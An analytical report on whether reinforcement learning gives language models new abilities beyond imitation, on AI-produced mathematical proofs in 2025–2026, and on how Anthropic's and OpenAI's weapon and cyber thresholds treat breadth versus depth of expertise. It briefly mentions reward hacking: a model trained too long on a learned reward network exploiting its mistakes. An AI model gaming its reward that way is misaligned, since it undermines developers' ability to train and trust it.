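Yue and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. To the base model, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable as the most predictable of its own. This suggests that training had not introduced an unfamiliar style of reasoning, but the researchers measured it on only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens in a text, so a thousand-token solution can have low perplexity even if it contains one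 decisive idea that the base model would almost never have tried.

Some of the loss at 256 attempts may also come from repeating a small set of problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through 2,000 problems about 29 times. By the end, the model solved 42.5% of its training problems in one attempt, but only 28.3% of new ones. DeepSeek went through its much larger set only 1.6 times. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained longer and on a larger scale would eventually beat the base model.

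Comparing the two versions at large *k* is still the best available way to tell whether training made the model more reliable or let it solve new problems, but it is a poor measure of what a user can get from the model. If someone runs a base model 256 times on an AIME problem and only one solution is correct, that solution is of little use without a checker to identify it, while a model that is right 60% of the time is useful.

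### Problems with no correct attempt

AlphaGo Zero learned from a random start, but a language model that started at random would almost never get a reward because, as Yue and colleagues point out, it has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves. Imitation training solves this by making sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps them close to what people write. Attempts far from human writing are usually nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back toward familiar methods.

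*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR learns from the model's own attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when none of them is correct, as happens with problems at the edge of the model's ability. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards are especially scarce when a model has had little exposure to a field or a style of reasoning. RLVR should therefore work best where imitation has already taught the model enough to produce some correct attempts.

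This explains why ordinary training might stall, but it doesn't prove that all reinforcement learning must. ProRL, a May 2025 study, presented evidence from prolonged training that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The curriculum paper argues that choosing better problems can also extend this range. It rightly proposes testing such claims by giving the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts, then checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails.

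A simplified example shows how a curriculum could pass that test. Suppose a problem takes three separate steps, and the base model gets each one right 0.1% of the time. Its chance of getting all three right is one in a billion, so training on this problem directly would almost never produce a reward. But each step also comes up alone in an easier problem, which the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, often enough to learn from. If training on the easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 60%, the chance of solving the original problem becomes 21.6%.

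The model already knew all three steps, yet it now often finds a solution that it would never have found before. The title of *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) gives the two ways to describe such a result. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which that paper cites, Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. For the question of superhuman depth, how far this process can go matters more than which description we choose. Human mathematicians also build proofs from steps that other people already know.

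The example assumes that a model that has mastered the steps will also combine them. Abreu and colleagues showed with two-hop questions that this isn't guaranteed. The example also assumes that somebody can supply easier problems that lead up to the hard one. In Go, self-play supplied these automatically.

Imitation can also extend the range of problems a model can solve, if it copies a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1. It beat the original base model at every number of attempts, including large ones. A small model can thus gain abilities from copying R1 that it didn't gain from RLVR, much as a chess network can reach grandmaster strength by copying Stockfish. But someone has to produce the stronger model first, and none exists for problems that no person or machine can yet solve.

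All of this concerns fields with checkable answers. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability". DeepSeek faced this problem when it trained R1 to be helpful in general conversation, where a second neural network had to score the answers. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could teach R1 to exploit the network's mistakes.

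### Byrnes on where the ability comes from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues, though without great confidence, that imitation is still the main source of what language models can do. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a model given a situation similar to one in its training data does what a person did next, which was usually something useful. He accepts that later training complicates this account but thinks it is still a good guide. In *Foom & Doom 2* he contrasts such models with human brains, whose competence he attributes entirely to reinforcement learning.

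In the discussion of his 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he gave several pieces of evidence that most of the ability comes from imitation training. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data for this training, which would be odd otherwise. Models do best on tasks that people have done many times, and struggle with unusual private software whose parts depend on one another in ways that nobody has described online. He also thought mathematicians agreed that the models had not yet come up with useful new concepts, despite their impressive results.

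Spending on data shows that imitation is necessary more than that it is sufficient, because a company would also buy data if reinforcement learning produced most of the ability but needed a good starting point. Yue and colleagues provide better evidence that imitation is sufficient by tracing the solutions of several trained models back to the base model. But how much credit imitation deserves depends on the number of attempts, and with a single attempt, most of R1-Zero's AIME score came from reinforcement learning.

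Shapira objected that novelty was no longer much of a barrier, because by 2026 coding agents could do in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes answered that so much code is available for training that almost any program resembles some of it. He admitted that the models had become more capable than he would have guessed, and he no longer says that they will plateau, since they can keep improving in some ways, as chess programs do, without ever matching people in others. But unless someone defines similarity before the test, any success could count as similar to something in the training data, and no success could refute his explanation.

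### Whether a model can imitate learning

Byrnes also argues that imitating something that learns can't give a system the ability to keep learning. This argument doesn't depend on his being right about the source of present abilities. He uses "learning" to mean building up new concepts over months or years, as a teenager does while becoming an expert, and doesn't count storing facts in a file.

Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its network's weights over a million steps. Suppose a transformer trains on a record of all those steps until it can predict the program's moves. Its weights are then frozen, as they are when people use a language model. The original program would keep getting better if it played on. To imitate that improvement, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without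 changing its own weights. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would discover the learning algorithm and run it. He thinks a real transformer will find only the best approximation that fits in a forward pass.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to language models with a thought experiment, in which a model is trained on text without any linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A passage about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who understands matrices, and the model would have to rebuild that chain of concepts in every forward pass. A person would need weeks or months to study the same books, but their brain would change as they learned.

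One critic replied that the model could write notes for itself. If it worked out a good explanation of matrices, it could read that explanation on later passes and start from there. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that suit the way it processes text. Byrnes answered that such notes would only be more textbook material. The critic still thought that a suitable note might exist for some future model, though he had become less sure. He also doubted that automating AI research would need conceptual learning this deep, since most of the necessary concepts are already in the training data.

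Another commenter argued that the limit Byrnes described comes from the transformer's architecture, not from how the model is trained. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't fit a long series of updates, each depending on the last, into one pass. Reinforcement learning wouldn't remove that limit, but an architecture that carries a changeable memory from step to step might. A third commenter reported training a small network of that kind to imitate a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps, and the network then kept learning successfully through step 100. The task, choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, is far simpler than inventing linear algebra, but the result suggests that imitating learning is possible in principle.

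Byrnes doesn't rule out continual learning in language models. By his definition, software that collected a model's best work and kept updating its weights would count as real learning. He doubts that such a closed loop would produce useful new concepts, but that is a prediction about a different method, and the argument about frozen weights doesn't support it.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, also think imitation has limits, but they are more confident about what comes next. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they credit human data with making language models so general, and predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. They argue that progress from human data alone is already slowing, according to TechTalks'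 *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence* (2025). Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us*, quotes them as saying that the knowledge from such data is "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science.

According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He compared present training to a student cramming for an exam and his alternative to a baby exploring the world.

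In this report's terms, Silver and Sutton expect human data to deliver breadth and experience to deliver depth. Byrnes also thinks the most capable learners improve by acting and updating their weights, and he expects AI systems of that kind eventually. But he sees them as a different type of AI, while Silver and Sutton present the change as already beginning. Yue and colleagues fall between the two positions. They find that models trained with current RLVR stay within the base model's abilities, and suggest that agents which interact with an environment over many turns, as Silver and Sutton propose, might exceed them. R1-Zero got only a very limited form of experience in training, because it wrote an answer, received a score and had no chance to revise.

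### Experiments that could settle it

Companies that build reasoning models could settle part of the dispute quickly, because they have both the base model and the trained one. They could take hard problems that the trained model solves reliably and run the base model 100,000 times on each, with the same limit on length. If the base model solves most of them, training has mainly added reliability. If it solves almost none, the claim that training only brings out existing ability becomes very hard to defend. Proofs and programs would suit this test better than numerical answers, which are easier to guess.

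Byrnes's claim about imitating a learner could be tested by training a transformer on records of the Breakout program that stop well before its best play, then checking whether the transformer keeps improving beyond anything in the records. Byrnes complains that papers claiming to have taught networks to learn in this way leave out this simple check. A commenter offered one such paper as a counterexample, but withdrew the claim after it turned out that the network had probably seen its teacher play much better than the published graph showed.

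Researchers could extend the linear algebra experiment to test all three views. One copy of the model would get only the textbooks, with its weights frozen. A second would practise on linear algebra problems with checkable answers while reinforcement learning updated its weights. Byrnes predicts that the first copy will fail. If RLVR can only bring out abilities that a model learned from human text, the second copy should fail too, because its training text contained no linear algebra. If only the second copy succeeded, the result would favour Silver and Sutton.

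Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a model can solve many matrix problems with long calculations in ordinary algebra. The researchers would have to find out whether it had formed concepts such as rank and eigenvectors or had only become very reliable at arithmetic. The experiment would also be expensive, because linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics. The researchers would have to filter an enormous body of text and then train a large model from scratch. Byrnes knew of nobody who had tried it.

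## Mathematics: from finding known results to proving new ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in a post on X, which he later deleted, that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists many of them as open or solved. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers.

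Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and got a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more. The search was useful because such papers can be hard to find when they are scattered and their authors use different terms for the same idea. But somebody already knew each answer, so this was skill selection and showed breadth.

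In the months that followed, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. They again helped mostly by searching the literature, but in many cases the models combined existing theorems into a proof that nobody had written down. This is skill generalization, and it produces new mathematics. It doesn't necessarily show superhuman depth, though, since some of these problems may have stayed open only because no specialist had spent much time on them.

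To show superhuman depth in mathematics, a model must find a proof that specialists had looked for and failed to find. Such a proof can consist entirely of known techniques, so whether a model can solve what the best experts couldn't is a separate question from whether it had a new idea. Mathematicians commenting on the results of 2026 often answer only one of these questions.

### Solving problems that specialists had worked on

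In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Once human mathematicians had seen the method, they understood it quickly enough to improve substantially on the result within weeks.

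On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this to be the cost of each solution and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. But according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems and failed.

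One of the ten problems concerned games in which a referee questions two players who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If the players can't always win one game, their chance of winning all of *n* games played at once should fall as *n* grows. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, as 1/*n* does. He left open whether it falls exponentially, as 0.9ⁿ does. For 100 games, 1/*n* is 1% and 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%.

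In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that this was one of his favorite problems and that he had always meant to return to it. A month before the announcement, he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. He presumed Astra's proof was correct because OpenAI had supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof begins where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion".

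Yuen's account suggests that combining knowledge from different fields can produce depth. He was probably as well placed as anyone to solve the problem, but the techniques he needed came from other fields. A model with knowledge of all those fields has an advantage over each specialist, even on a question from a single field, if it can identify which techniques apply.

### How OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes

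On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as stirring, with the density set to 1. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The institute would accept a proof of either, and a proof of breakdown could include an outside force as long as the force was smooth.

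Allowing a force doesn't make the problem easy, because the force has to be smooth. A mathematician could write down any motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the first equation and calculate the *f* needed to drive it, but that force would normally become infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the large terms in the equation have to cancel almost exactly while the fluid speeds up.

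Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed an approach to this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that most researchers in the area relied on computer simulations, while Martínez-Zoroa's methods did not use computers. He and Córdoba built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution driven by a smooth force, and combined them into a solution that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but the combined force was no longer smooth.

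Adding ripples together can destroy smoothness. Suppose the first ripple is half a unit high, and each later one is half as high and a quarter as wide as the one before. The heights add up to at most one unit, but each ripple is twice as steep as the last, so the slopes grow without limit. The remaining task was to find layers whose forces stayed smooth when combined.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, reached a solution:

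1. On 1 September, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. They suggested to some groups that fluids always stay smooth and to others that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force.
3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
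4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these on to the others.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would be a century. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

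Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on related problems with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The overall strategy therefore came largely from people. The agents supplied the step that the strategy's inventors had not managed, and Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves. The system outperformed the best specialists on this problem, but it had far more working time than they did and could build on their published work.

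OpenAI's model may also have had help from unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex in their own project, and Buckmaster said OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on those sessions, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had improved its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The two Euler results do differ, since only Buckmaster and Alpöge's has a force pushing the fluid.

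### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from the rules of logic. It doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved. So a person has to read the statement but doesn't have to follow the proof.

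A person also has to compare the Lean version with any paper that comes with it. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the one in its paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. Hansen still thought the Lean code contained a correct solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

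Even with these limits, checking by computer makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and someone runs it 10,000 times. On average it produces ten correct proofs and 9,990 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted 1% of the wrong ones would let through about 100 of them along with the ten correct ones. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, Lean accepts only the ten. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't recognize the correct attempt, but Lean makes it a practical way to prove theorems. In biology, by contrast, each of Swanson's suggestions needed a clinical trial to test it.

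Lean can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training needed problems with known answers, and it rewarded even wrong arguments that ended in the right answer. Lean needs only the statement to be proved and checks every step, so developers can reward a model for proving something that no person has proved. But this reward doesn't measure whether a proof is interesting or easy to understand.

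### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems after its performance on existing benchmarks had saturated.

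Nearly all the results this time came from one agent answering one prompt, rather than from thousands of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was open, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

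Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which a model can't find just by trying one case after another.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problems the model is good at. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific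 American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to find its own questions, an ability that Patel found missing.

About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found so far. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

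Finding the errors will take time because many of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Some results also depend on others in the release. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other manuscripts in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

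### A zero-free strip

The result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on the middle line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip, and these regions get thinner higher up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

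By symmetry, the strip also has no zeros with real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of it. The proof limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The first limit allows an error of around 10²¹ in that count, and the second around 10¹².

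Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had done this would immediately have won a Fields Medal. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The Lean statement is nine lines long, which leaves little room for a mistake there.

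Specialists had wanted such a result for generations, which makes this a strong case of superhuman depth. It's less clear how new the ideas are. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes by excluding others) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI also said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have needed far more than three hours of computing. A person edited the paper to make it easier to read.

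### Claims since October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had not shown that it rests on consistent foundations. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day he and Buckmaster claimed to have shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describe how far others had checked these claims.

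| Result | Who announced it | Computer-checked proof | Checks by others, as of late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | OpenAI | Yes | The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | Yes, about 1 million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI were satisfied that the code matched the problem |
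| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Yes, 17 million lines | Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Incomplete, because a data file was missing | None |

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, said Balaban's program had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. In his view, then, the model mainly supplied a large amount of highly skilled work on an approach a person had already found. He doesn't think the other half of the problem has a comparable starting point, and he guesses it is still far from a solution.

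Alpöge divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis differently. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Nobody has read the whole proof, so nobody can yet say with confidence how much of it is new.

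### What is known about the training

OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* calls it a general-purpose reasoning model. Willison quotes Bubeck, who described it as a "next-word prediction machine" that used no tools, and Brown, who said the company hadn't trained it specifically for the olympiad. Brown also said that it could think for hours and relied on recently developed techniques, which he didn't name.

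Bubeck's phrase describes only how the model produces text, one token at a time. A model that has had extensive reinforcement learning also writes this way, so the phrase doesn't show that imitation is responsible for the result.

The company said it had been training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof since 28 August, and that it switched the agents to a further trained version when one became available during the project. But it hasn't published the training data, what the training rewarded, or a comparison with the base model. It used Lean to check the proof after the agents had found it, and hasn't said whether proof checking was part of the training. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.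 OpenAI published estimates of the computing for the October release, but it published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

Large-scale search helped produce the Navier–Stokes proof, since thousands of agents tried different approaches and the researchers passed the most useful ideas along. For most of the October results, a single agent worked for a few hours, so search on that scale can't explain them. They must depend mainly on what the model learned in training and on its ability to reason at length. Reinforcement learning probably contributed to that ability, as it did in earlier reasoning models. The public record doesn't show how much it contributed, or whether the base model could already have found some of the proofs.

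OpenAI could find out by running the base model many times on problems for which the finished model has a Lean-checked proof. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, a thousand attempts at each of ten problems would cost $1 million to $10 million, comparable to what the company spent on Navier–Stokes. If an attempt succeeded, it would show that imitation alone can produce a proof that specialists had failed to find. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model may have learned the necessary mathematics but be unable to sustain a long argument.

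## Weapons and cyberattacks: how danger thresholds treat breadth and depth

AI developers publish thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A model could be dangerous without outperforming any specialist, because if it gave millions of people the knowledge that only trained biologists have now, a few of them might use that knowledge to kill. A model with superhuman depth might instead help one capable team make a weapon worse than any that exists. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds roughly separate these two dangers, but they don't always match the distinction between breadth and depth.

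### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 covers weapons that people already know how to make and that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and use them.

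CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic's footnotes suggest that such a team would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and that the specialists number in the hundreds. The weapon would have to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19.

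CB-1 covers the spread of existing expertise. To reach it, a model has to know roughly what trained specialists know and explain it to novices, but it doesn't have to beat the specialists at anything. Breadth makes this easier because a weapon draws on several fields, and a novice can ask one model instead of finding a helpful expert in each. The model in the imaginary 50-field exam, which scored 80% where the specialists scored 90%, might well reach CB-1.

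CB-2 is closer to a depth threshold, but it doesn't require superhuman depth. If hundreds of people have the necessary expertise, a model could replace one of them without being better than the best. A model could also have superhuman depth and still not reach CB-2. If it designed weapons better than any living specialist but couldn't help with a later stage of the work, the team would still have to recruit someone for that stage. CB-2 therefore requires roughly the ability of a leading specialist across a whole project.

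### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

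| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Human comparison in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known kinds of weapons and use them | People with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Let a well-resourced team develop and deploy novel weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist | One of perhaps hundreds of specialists |
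| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | None |
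| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets from a high-level goal | None |

In biology, OpenAI's High level closely resembles CB-1. The Critical level is harder to classify. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which goes beyond what people have done. But a model connected to laboratory equipment would also reach it by producing a known, regulated threat with no human help. Such a model would be dangerous because nobody would have to train or recruit the people who now do the work, even if it had no knowledge that people lack.

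The cyber levels depend even less on how a model's expertise compares with a human's. Skilled attackers can already do what the High level describes, and OpenAI's concern is that automation would let them do far more of it. That advantage comes from working faster and running many copies. The Critical level requires a model to exploit zero-days, which are flaws that nobody else knows about. This doesn't require superhuman depth, since human researchers also find zero-days. A model no better than a good researcher could reach the Critical level if it worked across many well-protected systems without supervision.

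Both companies measure some of their thresholds against a fixed date. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 comparison assumes a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the resources they would otherwise have, so it depends on the date chosen. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, has a 4% chance with models already available, and would have a 5% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is four percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only one point against the models already available. Without a fixed date, a series of small improvements could add up to a large danger while no single model crossed the threshold.

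### Which models have reached them

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards in 2025. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported tests that included virology questions and uplift trials, and the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026, had likely crossed CB-1. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

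By then Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2. In May it wrote in its version log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier wording as focused on assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, treats it as a softening.

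The iXBT reading is somewhat persuasive. A model that cuts a team's work from a year to a month helps the team a great deal, but the team may still need its leading specialist. Such a model would be much more likely to cross a threshold for assistance than one for replacing the specialist, so the new wording is closer to a test of depth.

Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, show the difference. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card on exercises in which participants worked through set scenarios with the model. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, or about seven times as long. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.

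But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The model had therefore made the participants much faster without supplying the judgment they would want from a leading specialist, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi agreed with the decision but complained that the company hadn't said what result would have changed it.

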